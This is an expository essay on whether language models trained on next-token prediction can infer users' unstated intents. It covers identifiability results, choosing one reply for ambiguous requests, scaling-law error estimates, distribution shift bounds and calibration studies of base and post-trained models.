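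The experiments support the result where text does reveal the concept. In simulations, a linear classifier recovered the hidden concepts more accurately as the number of observed variables grew. Liu and colleagues also tested Llama and Pythia models on 27 pairs of texts that differ in a single two-valued concept. The difference between the internal vectors of a pair aligned well with a classifier trained for that concept, and much less with classifiers for the other concepts. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) derives a similar result for individual concepts, and its examples include tense, plurality, sentiment and topic, which a reader can usually identify from the text. It seems that next-token training can make a network encode what the text reveals about a writer. These theorems give no grounds for expecting the network to encode anything about the writer that the text doesn't reveal.

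### Meaning, form and goals

Critics of language models have made a much broader claim, that a model can never learn what people mean from text alone. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) traces the argument to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intentions behind them. They argue that training data contain the expressions but not the intentions, so a model trained on them cannot learn the relation. Philosophers traditionally distinguish linguistic meaning, which an expression has in any context, from speaker meaning, which is what someone intends to communicate by using it. C and R writers use "fix" with the same linguistic meaning but different speaker meanings.

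Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) formalized the argument in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. Programmers often write assertions, lines of code that check whether two expressions have the same value. Because the assertions they write usually pass, these lines give indirect evidence about what the code means. The paper considers a learner that can check whether any two expressions have equal values in any context. If every expression has the same value wherever it appears, the learner can succeed by going through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one equal to the expression, then using that string's position to represent the expression's meaning.

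The learner can fail if values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of short Python programs that check whether a number $n$ is less than a hidden number $M$. If $M$ is infinite, the answer is always yes. Suppose the learner asks about numbers up to $n = 1000$ and always gets a yes. It would have gotten the same answers if $M$ were 1,001, so it cannot tell the two cases apart. The same problem arises after any finite number of questions. Merrill and colleagues add that the result would still hold if the learner could ask an all-knowing source about speakers' intents.

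This is a smaller obstacle for intents than it first appears. The result requires the learner to be right in every context, however large the number, after finitely many questions. With an upper limit on $n$, the learner could find $M$ by repeatedly halving the range, in about 20 questions for numbers below a million. With unlimited data covering every program in the family, the learner would know $M$ exactly. The ambiguity in the thanks example is harder to remove, because with only two signals it remains even with unlimited data and even if a rough estimate would do. Merrill and colleagues also say that they have proved nothing about natural languages, although they expect something similar to hold there.

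In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who can already predict everything a person will do and wants to know what the person values. They describe the person by a reward function, which scores outcomes, and a planner, which turns a reward function into actions. The observer has to infer both because people are not fully rational. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. They do this by choosing a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the rewards are.

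Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations does not rule out such silly planners. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. By that measure, some of the silliest explanations, such as that the person has no preferences and just acts this way, are close to the simplest possible. Sensible explanations probably need longer programs, because they have to include a lot of detail about human biases. For any sensible explanation that does fit, there is another that also fits and is about equally simple, in which the person wants the opposite and is systematically bad at getting it.

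Someone who says thanks after a typo correction may have wanted the typos fixed, or may have wanted them left in and say thanks when disappointed. The frequencies do not exclude the second explanation, though we reject it at once. The three-signal theorem leaves a mild form of the same gap because it recovers the groups without their labels. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others are likely to want and how they try to get it, which do not come from observing behaviour alone.

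Language models seem able to avoid this problem because people write down their normative assumptions. Novels, advice columns and forum arguments often explain why people act as they do. A strong chess player who makes a weak move in a tournament has probably blundered, while the same move against a small child may be an attempt to lose. A model trained on enough such text can predict which explanation people would give in each case, so it has access to assumptions that an observer who saw only the behaviour would lack.

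This is a good reply to the mirror-image problem, because it explains why a model could associate thanks with satisfaction and attach the right labels to groups that behave differently. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that judgements of other people's behaviour vary between cultures, and that individuals change their answers when the questions are reordered. The text contains many sets of normative assumptions, and a perfect predictor reproduces the mixture.

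The reply is much weaker when applied to one user's unstated purpose. Shared assumptions make it very likely that someone who asks for a fix wants a better paragraph, but they don't determine whether this person wants C or R if people who want C and people who want R use the same words and behave the same way afterwards. Forum users may write that "people who ask for a fix nearly always mean typos", and a model will predict that sentence as often as they write it. But those users had no better evidence of the askers' intents than the model has, so they may be wrong. Even a correct figure of 70% would describe only the group. If a student wants a rewrite because her tutor complained about her style, and she tells nobody, her message looks the same as any other request to fix a paragraph.

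### What would tell the intents apart

The simplest remedy is to ask the user which they want. Suppose someone replies, "Only the errors, or a full rewrite?", and 98% of C writers answer "only the errors", as do the 2% of R writers who misread the question. If 70% of writers want C, 69.2% of answers will be "only the errors". An observer doesn't know exactly how often people misread the question, but it is in ordinary English, so high rates are unlikely. If each rate is between 0 and 4%, the share of C writers must be between 68% and 72%, whereas two rounds of thanks, with unknown rates, left that share between 20% and 90%.

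Later choices can also help distinguish the intents, without a question. Given a corrected version and a rewritten one, the writer may keep one of them or paste half of each into the essay. Outcomes help too, such as whether the writer submits the paragraph as it stands or comes back an hour later with the same paragraph and a longer explanation. Signals of different kinds also share fewer causes. Politeness affects how often someone says thanks, but it should have little effect on which paragraph ends up in the essay. An answer, a choice and an outcome are therefore closer to the independence that Kruskal's theorem requires than three rounds of thanks are.

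Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, make a similar point about the hidden steps in written solutions. They prove that training data identify these steps under certain conditions, one of which is that different steps leave different visible traces. For example, given 2(x + 3) = 14, a solver who divides first writes x + 3 = 7, and one who expands first writes 2x + 6 = 14. If a solver writes only "x = 4", the text doesn't show which method they used.

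They also warn about incomplete records. If the examples show only some of the valid solutions, the training data is the same as it would be if those were the only valid solutions. The larger the hidden part, the more the visible set differs from the full set. Similarly, if 40% of the people who ask for a fix in a conversation never return to the thread, the remaining threads may reveal exactly what the other 60% wanted but give no information about the people who left. People who answer a clarifying question may also differ from those who ignore it.

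### One reply for every plausible sender

Sometimes the assistant has to reply without further evidence. It receives the same text from C senders and R senders, so it cannot treat them differently, and choosing a reply amounts to choosing a policy for everyone who sends that message. It therefore helps to ask which reply does well across both groups, and answering that may not require knowing the exact share of each.

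Suppose the assistant can correct the errors, rewrite the paragraph, or correct the errors and add a suggested rewrite underneath. The values below are invented, and 1 means the reply fully suits the sender. The last column gives each reply's maximum regret, which is the most it could fall short of the best of the three if the share of C senders could be anywhere from 20% to 90%.

| Reply | Value to a C sender | Value to an R sender | Average if 70% want C | Largest regret |
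|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct only | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Rewrite only | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Correct, with a suggested rewrite below | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.04 |

The combined reply is the best of the three when the share of C senders is between about 22% and 83%, so an assistant can give it without knowing whether the share is 50% or 70%. Outside that range it is nearly the best. Giving a correction to a random 70% of senders and a rewrite to the other 30% would match the proportions of intents when 70% are C senders, but the average value would be only 0.69. An assistant therefore needs more than a correct belief about intents to decide how to reply.

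Anthropic's constitution for Claude recommends imagining the full range of people who might plausibly send a message and asking which way of responding would be best overall. When a reply could do serious harm, rare misuse can outweigh the benefit to everyone else. For example, if a reply has a value of 1 for almost everyone but −10,000 when one sender in a thousand misuses it, its average value is about −9. The best choice then depends heavily on the share of harmful senders, which the model has to guess if the text doesn't distinguish them from the rest.

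How well the combined reply does also depends on which intents count as plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, if a person's goals could be anything, then for every policy there is some goal under which its regret is at least half of the worst possible. The combined reply does well only because the table leaves out most of what a sender could want. For example, a teacher preparing a proofreading exercise might want more errors in the paragraph, and none of the three replies would suit her. Leaving her out is reasonable, but it relies on a normative assumption about people who ask for a fix.

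## Capacity, finite data and errors on rare requests

No real model matches its training text exactly, so some KL divergence always remains. A model with low average loss can still have very inaccurate beliefs about rare requests.

### Why training stops short of the minimum

The shortfall has three parts: approximation error, estimation error and optimisation error.

Approximation error arises when no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true distribution. Lecture notes from Stanford show that, with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, minimising cross-entropy then leads to the setting closest to the true distribution in KL divergence. For the precise conditions, the notes cite Halbert White's 1982 paper on misspecified models in Econometrica. White's later book on the subject covers data whose observations depend on one another, as words in a text do. In a review of the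 book, Cosma Shalizi notes that some kinds of misspecification prevent even convergence to the closest setting.

"Closest" here means closest on average over the training text, so common contexts count for more than rare ones. Suppose 90% of the messages reading "Can you fix this paragraph?" come from general forums, where 75% of writers want the errors corrected (C). The other 10% come from fiction workshops, where only 25% want C and the rest want a rewrite (R). Overall, 70% want C. A network too small to use the difference between the two kinds of site has to give one forecast for both. If the writer's next remark fully reveals the intent, the best single forecast of C is 0.70. This is 5 percentage points too low for the forums, which adds 0.006 nats to the expected loss there, and 45 points too high for the workshops, which adds 0.430 nats. The average added loss is only 0.049 nats, and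 no other single forecast makes it smaller.

Estimation error comes from having a finite sample. An estimate based on counting the intents of 50 such writers would typically miss the true 70% share by 6 or 7 points, while with 5,000 writers the error would typically be under 1 point. Rare intents are harder to estimate. If 1% of writers want something else, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 100 contains none of them. A model fitted by pure counting would then give that intent a probability of zero, making the KL divergence infinite. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same simple case to show how a single missing outcome can dominate the KL divergence. Neural networks do better than counting because they pool evidence from similar requests, such as "can you fix this sentence?". Pooling can also cause errors if people who paste a sentence usually want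 something different from people who paste a paragraph.

Optimisation error remains because training takes a limited number of steps. Developers commonly train on most of the text only once, so the final parameters do not minimise the loss even on the training sample.

### What scaling laws measure

Researchers have tried to measure these errors by training many models of different sizes and fitting a curve to their losses. The best-known curve comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. For a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens, they proposed

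$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The floor $E$ is the loss of an ideal predictor and should correspond to the entropy of the text. The term with $N$ is approximation error, the amount by which even a perfectly trained network with $N$ parameters has a higher loss than the ideal predictor. The term with $D$ combines estimation and optimisation error. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated $E$ at 1.69 nats per token. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

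Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit from 240 data points recovered from the colours in one of the original figures. They got a floor of 1.82 (standard error 0.03). One of the original researchers confirmed that the first fit had stopped before it converged, so optimisation error affected even a five-parameter curve. Putting Chinchilla's parameter count and number of training tokens into both formulas gives the following losses in nats per token.

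| Fit | Floor $E$ | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.921 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

If the floor is the entropy of the text, the other two terms add up to the model's KL divergence. This sum is 0.23 nats per token in the original fit and 0.16 in the re-fit. The two estimates of the floor differ by 0.12 nats, which is nearly as large as the divergence a developer would want to know.

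Later work has supported the curve's recommended ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter more than the exact value of its floor. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found the parameter counts in the original paper ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but the ratio hardly changed whichever counts they used. When they added or subtracted a constant from every count, however, the fitted floor ranged from 1.565 to 1.897. The floor also depends on the collection of text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same form to runs on C4, a cleaned web collection, and its coefficients give a floor of about 1.87.

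Extrapolation adds further uncertainty. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and searched for other curves that fitted each set at least as well as the standard fit. Within a single set, these curves' estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss well beyond the observed runs differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Some of this came from poor optimisation, since the standard fits missed the best achievable fit by between 2% and 180%. Better optimisation would not remove all of it, because on one synthetic set the estimates from two curves within 1% of the best fit still differed by a factor of about 75. The right form for the curve is also uncertain. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that its predictions got worse as the gap in computation between the fitted runs and the predicted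 ones grew, and *Skaling* (2026) fits several sets of runs better with a formula in which the effects of size and data interact.

Even knowing the floor exactly would reveal very little about a model's beliefs over intent, because the floor depends on the text and not the model. A collection full of ambiguous requests has a higher floor than one in which people explain what they want, and a model can reach the floor on either. The fitted floor also includes any error that stays the same as models grow. If no network in the series learned to use some clue about what writers want, the fit would count the resulting constant loss as entropy. The KL divergence, even if known exactly, is an average over all tokens, most of which have nothing to do with anyone's intent.

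### How an average hides a rare mistake

A model that puts 90% on C when the true share is 70% pays an extra 0.154 nats if the next token fully reveals the intent. If one token in 1,000 turns on intent in this way and the model is equally wrong each time, its average loss rises by

$$\frac{1}{1000} \times 0.154 \approx 0.00015 \text{ nats}$$

In the fit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the standard error of the loss floor is about 200 times the reduction in loss from correcting every one of these mistakes. By the same fit, doubling Chinchilla's training data would lower its loss by 0.017 nats, over 100 times that reduction. A developer who watched only the average loss could not tell whether the model's beliefs about intent had improved.

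Training can still correct such mistakes, because each token that depends on intent produces its own error signal. But a network with limited capacity and training time reduces its loss more by improving other predictions. How much it learns about intent therefore depends on how much capacity and training this requires, and on whether the same knowledge also helps with other predictions.

Models with similar cross-entropy can also differ widely in other abilities. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested small language models that had been heavily compressed by storing each parameter with fewer bits. Two of the compressed models had perplexities (the exponential of the cross-entropy) of 24.8 and 25.0, a difference of less than 0.01 nats in cross-entropy, but one could define 60.4% of a set of rare words and the other 29.1%. The two models come from different families, which may divide text into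 tokens differently, so their perplexities are not strictly comparable. Perplexity did identify the compressed models that were too damaged to use. It seems to be a reasonable test for general damage but a poor measure of any one uncommon ability.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) reports that Fang and colleagues (2024) classified 9% of tokens in natural text as key. Perplexity on those tokens had a correlation of about −0.96 with performance on downstream tasks, so models that predicted them better tended to perform better. Perplexity on the remaining 91% had almost no correlation with performance. Nobody selected the key tokens for what they reveal about intent, so the result supports only the general point that a small part of the text can carry most of the useful information.

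Chen and colleagues suggest looking at the whole spread of errors instead of the average. Take a response $y$ from the true distribution and divide its true probability by the model's. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio. Their alternative, the coverage profile, is the share of responses for which the ratio is at least some number $M$. In other words, it measures how often the model underestimates a genuine response by a factor of $M$ or more. For $M$ of at least $e$, they prove that

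$$\text{share underestimated by a factor of } M \text{ or more} \;\le\; \frac{D(p\,\|\,q)}{\ln M - 1}$$

With a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, the model can underestimate the probability of at most 0.28% of responses by a factor of 100 or more. This limit is reassuring if the response is a single token. For a 200-token response with the same error at each token, the KL divergence is 2 nats and the limit rises to 55%, which makes it nearly useless.

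In practice, coverage can be much better than this limit. Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph reasoning task and found that the KL divergence after training grew in proportion to the length of the sequence, while coverage did not get worse. They also prove that next-token training can improve coverage faster than it improves cross-entropy. This helps methods that draw many responses and keep the best one, because they only need good responses to turn up occasionally. Good coverage is less helpful for judging intent. A model that puts 99% on C when the true share is 70% underestimates the probability of what R writers say by a factor of at most 30, so it would pass a test that looks only for hundredfold errors.

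### When the mix of contexts changes

A model's average loss depends on the text it is measured on. Conversations with an assistant contain far more requests than web pages do, so errors on requests that added little to the average loss during training may add a lot once people use the model.

We can put a limit on the damage. Divide contexts into types $c$, with a share $p(c)$ of the training text and a share $r(c)$ of what the deployed model sees. Let $D(c)$ be the model's KL divergence after a context of type $c$. Assume that the text which follows each context has the same distribution in both places, and that no type is more than $W$ times as common in deployment as in training, so $r(c) \le W\,p(c)$. Since $D(c)$ is never negative,

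$$\sum_c r(c)\,D(c) \;\le\; W \sum_c p(c)\,D(c)$$

The expected KL divergence in deployment is at most $W$ times its value in training. If $W$ is 2, a model with an expected KL divergence of 0.01 nats in training has one of at most 0.02 nats in deployment.

The limit is very loose for rare contexts. If the model is perfect everywhere else, an average error of 0.01 nats allows an error of 1 nat on a type of context that makes up 1% of the training text, and 100 nats on a type that makes up 0.01%. Requests to fix a pasted paragraph might make up one in 10,000 contexts in the training text and one in 20 in an assistant's conversations. $W$ is then at least 500, so at best the bound guarantees an average error below 5 nats.

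Pinsker's inequality translates nats into probabilities. For any event $A$, such as a narrow remark about spelling or grammar,

$$|p(A) - q(A)| \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,D(p\,\|\,q)}$$

An error of 0.01 nats means the model's probability for any event is within about 7 percentage points of the truth. An error of 0.154 nats allows a gap of 28 points, although the forecast of 0.9 that produced that error was only 20 points off. At 1 nat the inequality allows a gap of 71 points, and at 2 nats or more it allows any gap.

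Pinsker's limit on the error in the text prediction also limits the error in the implied belief about intent. In the original example, 90% of C writers and 20% of R writers go on with a narrow remark, a difference of 70 points, so an error in the belief about C shifts the prediction by 0.7 times as much. Dividing Pinsker's limit by 0.7 gives the limit on the error in the belief, which is 10 points for a KL divergence of 0.01 nats. If the two kinds of writer differed by only 7 points, the same divergence would give a limit of about 100 points, which allows any belief.

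These formulas imply that the error after this message must stay below 0.00245 nats to guarantee that the implied belief in C is within 5 percentage points of the truth. If such messages make up one in 10,000 contexts, and we count each remark as a single token, the average training error would have to be below 0.00000025 nats to guarantee this. Chinchilla's estimated error is several hundred thousand times larger.

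This bound describes the worst case, in which all of the model's errors fall on a single kind of request. The training objective does not specifically reward this. If the error were the same after every context, changing the mix of requests would not change the average error. The bound shows only that a low average loss does not rule out bad beliefs about rare requests. A developer has to measure the errors on those requests to find out how bad the beliefs are.

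This kind of change does no harm when the fit is exact, because every $D(c)$ is then zero wherever training text exists, and the average stays at zero however large $W$ is. But the best forecast for the small network that gave one forecast for forums and workshops depends on how much text comes from each. With equal amounts, its best forecast of C would fall from 0.70 to 0.50. A larger network that could use the difference between the sites would give 0.75 and 0.25 under either mix.

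The bound fails if some kinds of context never occur in the training text, because then no finite $W$ exists. It also doesn't cover a change in the share of people sending the same message who want C. If that share differs between the training text and an assistant's users, even a model that fits the training text exactly can be wrong about those users.

### Underestimating rare sentences

It is hard to check whether errors concentrate on rare text, because nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, avoided this problem by making an artificial language. They trained a medium-sized GPT-2 on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated the sentences it generated as the language to be learned, so they could calculate each sentence's exact probability. They then trained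 new models on a million of these sentences and compared the models' probabilities with the true ones on 500,000 others.

The models underestimated the probability of most test sentences, especially the rarer ones. Some underestimation is expected, because the average shortfall in log-probability on sentences drawn from a language is the KL divergence, which is positive for any imperfect model. The greater error on rare sentences is more informative, though sentence length may explain part of it, since longer sentences tend to be less probable and give the model more chances to make errors.

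After about five passes over the training sentences, the medium GPT-2 model gave them almost exactly the right probabilities, whether they were common or rare, but it still underestimated the probabilities of test sentences. LeBrun and colleagues then gave their models fresh sentences throughout training, up to 30 million in total. Errors fell at first and then levelled off, and they remained largest for the rarest sentences. Limited capacity is unlikely to explain the GPT-2 models' errors, because a network of the same kind had generated the language. The remaining possible causes are finite data and imperfect optimisation.

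If a model gives genuine sentences too little probability, it must give other strings too much. LeBrun and colleagues randomly swapped, deleted, inserted or replaced tokens in each test sentence, making up to 30 changes, and found that the model overestimated the probability of the garbled results. It had not overestimated the probability of common sentences. The networks spread their probability too evenly, giving too much to strings that almost never occur in the language.

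The models were small by current standards, and the researchers acknowledge that their artificial language may have less structure than a natural one. Many rare sentences also express common requests, because almost any sentence of ordinary length is rare as an exact string. The experiment makes it less plausible that errors are spread evenly over text, but it doesn't measure how badly a model misjudges an unusual intent.

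### Errors that build up over long generations

If a model generates a string whose probability it overestimates, it must then continue from text that hardly ever occurs in its training data. The ratio $W$ in the bound, which compares the contexts the model continues from with those it was trained on, can therefore grow with every token.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares a model's entropy, its average loss on text it generates itself, with its average loss on text written by people. The two are equal if the model matches human text exactly. They can also be equal when it doesn't, since a model that always gives C and R a 50% chance each has an entropy and a loss of 0.693 nats whatever the true shares are. But a growing difference does show that the model fails to match human text.

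The study covered four families of models, Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote continuations of up to 1,024 tokens for 5,000 openings each from Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems. On human text, the loss per token stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on. On text that base models had generated, the entropy per token kept rising. Cao and colleagues cite a theoretical result that allows such a rise. If a model's KL divergence is $\varepsilon$ nats per token, its entropy at token $t$ can differ from its loss by as much as $\varepsilon + \sqrt{\varepsilon t}$. For a divergence of 0.01 nats per token, this limit is 0.11 nats at the first token and 3.2 nats at the thousandth.

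On prose (Wikipedia and the stories), a tenfold increase in parameters barely changed the gap in the two older families, Llama 2 and Pythia, and reduced it by roughly a quarter in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. On code, it reduced the gap by more than a third in the older families and by more than half in the newer ones. Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer models benefit from a late stage of training on better and less varied text, but most developers have not published enough detail to check this.

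The proposed explanation for the slow progress is that more data keeps bringing in new rare tokens. In a simplified model, the generator derails whenever it produces a token that it saw only once in training. If the $k$-th most common token has a frequency proportional to $1/k^{a}$, the chance of producing such a token after training on $m$ tokens is proportional to $m^{1/a - 1}$. For code, the measured value of $a$ is about 1.5, so ten times as much data cuts the chance by about half. For prose, $a$ is close to 1, so the chance barely falls. The predicted rates are fairly close to the measured ones, but three sources of text are too few to establish the relationship.

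The usual remedies make the model less random, for instance by removing unlikely tokens before each choice. Generated text becomes more coherent, but the model's loss on human text goes up. This may make the model worse at handling rare intents, because an unusual but sincere request is also unlikely text. Cao and colleagues prove that a developer could close the gap without raising the loss, given an accurate way to predict how random each possible continuation would become. Their procedure needs a separate predictor for every position and every possible token, so they consider it impractical.

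## Calibration without a perfect fit

A model that doesn't match its training text can still be calibrated, which is a weaker standard. Forecasts are calibrated if events happen as often as predicted, so that it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. The true probabilities are always calibrated, but so are many cruder forecasts. If 70% of the writers who ask someone to fix a paragraph want the errors corrected (C) and the rest want a rewrite (R), a model that always gives C a probability of 0.7 is calibrated, even if half of the writers add details that make their intent obvious and the model ignores them.

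### Adjustments that would lower the loss

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that minimising a loss such as cross-entropy does not always produce calibrated forecasts, though many people believe it does. The paper's counterexample uses logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to yes-or-no outcomes. Half of the cases are "no", with a measurement $x$ spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half are "yes", with $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 3. In the overlap, from −1 to 1, the right forecast is 0.5, and everywhere else the outcome is certain. The curve with the lowest cross-entropy reaches about 0.81 just below $x = 1$, where only half the outcomes are "yes". Logistic regression could have produced a calibrated forecast by giving 0.5 everywhere, but that has a higher loss.

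Replacing every forecast between 0.19 and 0.81 with 0.5, every lower forecast with 0, and every higher forecast with 1 would make the curve perfect. Logistic regression cannot make this adjustment because the adjusted curve is not one of the S-shaped curves it can produce.

Błasiok and colleagues turn this observation into a general condition. Let $f(x)$ be the forecast, $\ell$ a strictly proper loss such as cross-entropy, and $\kappa$ any rule that replaces each forecast with another number. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated if and only if, for every $\kappa$,

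$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(y, f(x))] \le \mathbb{E}[\ell(y, \kappa(f(x)))]$$

The proof groups the cases by forecast. If the event happens in 70% of the cases with a forecast of 0.7, no other single number gives a lower loss for that group, because the loss is proper. If it happens in only 60% of them, replacing 0.7 with 0.6 lowers the loss. A predictor is locally loss-optimal if no adjustment based only on its forecasts can lower its loss. Its loss may still be far above that of the best predictor.

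We cannot expect a neural network to satisfy this exactly, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version. They allow only smooth adjustments, which a small network could compute. Let $G$ be the largest reduction in cross-entropy that any such adjustment could achieve. Their results imply

$$\text{smooth calibration error} \le \sqrt{G/2}$$

The smooth calibration error measures how much forecast errors vary systematically with the forecast, and is zero only when calibration is perfect. If no smooth adjustment can reduce the cross-entropy loss by more than 0.001 nats, this error is at most 0.022. A similar bound holds in the other direction, so a predictor that such an adjustment would improve a lot must be poorly calibrated.

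The argument that training produces a locally optimal network is informal. A deep network could carry out a smooth adjustment with a few extra layers, or perhaps with the layers it already has. If such an easy improvement existed, training would probably have found it. Błasiok and colleagues state that this is a conjecture about the training algorithm.

The argument for calibration concerns the loss on new data. An earlier generation of image classifiers fit small training datasets almost perfectly. Their training loss was therefore a poor guide to their loss on new images, and they were often badly calibrated. Language models usually train on most of their text only once, so their training loss stays close to their loss on new text.

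### From tokens to meanings

A model can word the same answer in many ways, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", so we cannot read its confidence in Paris directly from calibrated next-token probabilities. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument about local optimality to meanings.

They start with a collapsing function $B$, which takes a prompt $x$ and a continuation $z$ and assigns the continuation to one of a finite number of classes. All three sentences above would go into the class "Paris". Adding up the model's probabilities for the continuations in each class gives its distribution over classes:

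$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B(x,z)=k} q(z \mid x)$$

A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its most likely class. The model is $B$-confidence-calibrated if, among prompts where its confidence is 70%, that class is correct 70% of the time, and likewise for every other confidence level.

An adjustment that changes only this confidence multiplies, for each prompt, the probability of every continuation in the most likely class by the same factor $e^{\tau}$, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The number $\tau$ may depend only on the model's confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is $B$-confidence-calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its cross-entropy. The theorem holds for any collapsing function, even if its classes have nothing to do with meaning.

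A language model can't adjust whole answers directly, because it produces one token at a time. Let $g$ be the probability that the answer will end up in the most likely class if it continues with a particular token. To carry out the adjustment, the model has to multiply that token's probability by

$$1 - g + g\,e^{\tau}$$

and then rescale. Suppose the model gives Paris 70% and Rome 30%, when it should give Paris 60%. The required factor $e^{\tau}$ is 0.643. If the answer opens with "The", Paris and Rome are still as likely as before, so that token keeps its probability. The probability of opening with "Paris" must fall by 14%, and that of opening with "Rome" must rise by 33%. To make these changes, the model needs to represent, before the first token, that its confidence is 70% and where each opening is likely to lead.

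This is why the theory's main condition is that a model must be able to predict its own distribution over answers before it starts writing. It doesn't have to know which answer is correct. Some of the steps are better supported than others.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| If the model can predict its own distribution over classes, the adjustments are easy to learn | Proof that a small circuit could compute them, given the values of $g$; no proof that training would learn them |
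| Pretraining leaves no easily learned adjustment unused | An assumption, with a proof of a weaker statement about networks of different sizes |
| If no such adjustment lowers the loss, the model is calibrated over classes | Full proof, in both directions |

The argument does not extend to the whole distribution over classes. Calibrating every probability at once involves far more possible adjustments, and with many classes there are too many to learn from a realistic amount of data. The survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) lists efficient and meaningful definitions of calibration for many classes and for generated text among its open questions.

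### Tests on questions with known answers

Nakkiran and colleagues tested base and post-trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, including Qwen, Mistral and Llama models, on four datasets. These covered school mathematics (GSM8K), mostly competition-level mathematics (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA) and difficult factual questions (SimpleQA). Each prompt began with five solved examples that set the answer style, which was a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning.

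For each question, the researchers drew 50 answers and sorted them by meaning, using simple text matching for most of the mathematics and another language model for the rest. If 35 of the 50 answers meant Paris, the confidence was 70%, and they checked whether Paris was correct. They repeated this for up to 10,000 questions per dataset, in more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and style.

Base models that answered without step-by-step reasoning were nearly all well calibrated. Calibration was about as good for full sentences as for single words, which suggests that it concerns the answer and not its phrasing. It was also unrelated to accuracy. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer had roughly the right confidence in their answers, although they made many more mistakes. Evidently, a model can be calibrated in this sense without being close to the minimum loss.

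Base models became underconfident on the mathematics datasets when they used step-by-step reasoning, known as chain of thought. When they worked through a school mathematics problem many times, their most common answer was almost always correct, but it might account for only a modest majority of the attempts, or less. The theory allows for this because a model that needs to reason cannot predict its final answer in advance. Mathematics itself was not the cause, since base models were calibrated on the same problems when they had to answer immediately.

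The researchers also tested the condition directly. They added a rank-8 LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters that leaves the original ones unchanged, to each of five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each adapter to state immediately the answer that the model would eventually give, right or wrong. The five models and three answer styles gave 15 cases, all on GSM8K. Where the adapter could accurately predict the model's distribution over answers, the model tended to be well calibrated. Most of the cases with poor prediction and poor calibration involved chain of thought, so the correlation adds only limited evidence beyond the comparison of styles. The smallest model's full-sentence answers were also hard to predict and poorly calibrated, which fits the pattern.

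A comparison of three related models tested how the loss affects calibration. The first was the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1, the second was that model after further training on demonstrations, and the third was the second model after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. The DPO version was much worse calibrated than the other two. This fits the theory, since training on demonstrations still minimises cross-entropy and DPO does not.

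*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found a similar difference with a simpler method, comparing six base models with their post-trained versions on multiple-choice questions. The average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 0.04 to 0.10 for the base models and from 0.11 to 0.42 for the post-trained versions in their usual chat format. When asked to state their confidence as a percentage, the base models had gaps of 0.17 to 0.52. So good calibration in a base model's probabilities doesn't imply good calibration in the confidence it states.

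### From correct answers to intents

It does not follow that base models are also calibrated about what people want, because $B$ would have to sort texts by intent, and its only input is the text. The nearest substitute is for $B$ to sort the writer's next sentence into narrow remarks about spelling or grammar and broad ones about how the paragraph reads.

Suppose a model is calibrated on these remarks, so that when it assigns a probability of 0.69 to a narrow remark, 69% of writers make one. If C writers make narrow remarks 90% of the time and R writers 20%, as before, then 70% of the writers of these messages are C writers, which matches the model's implied belief. Calibration about remarks then carries over to intents, unless both kinds of writer continue in the same way.

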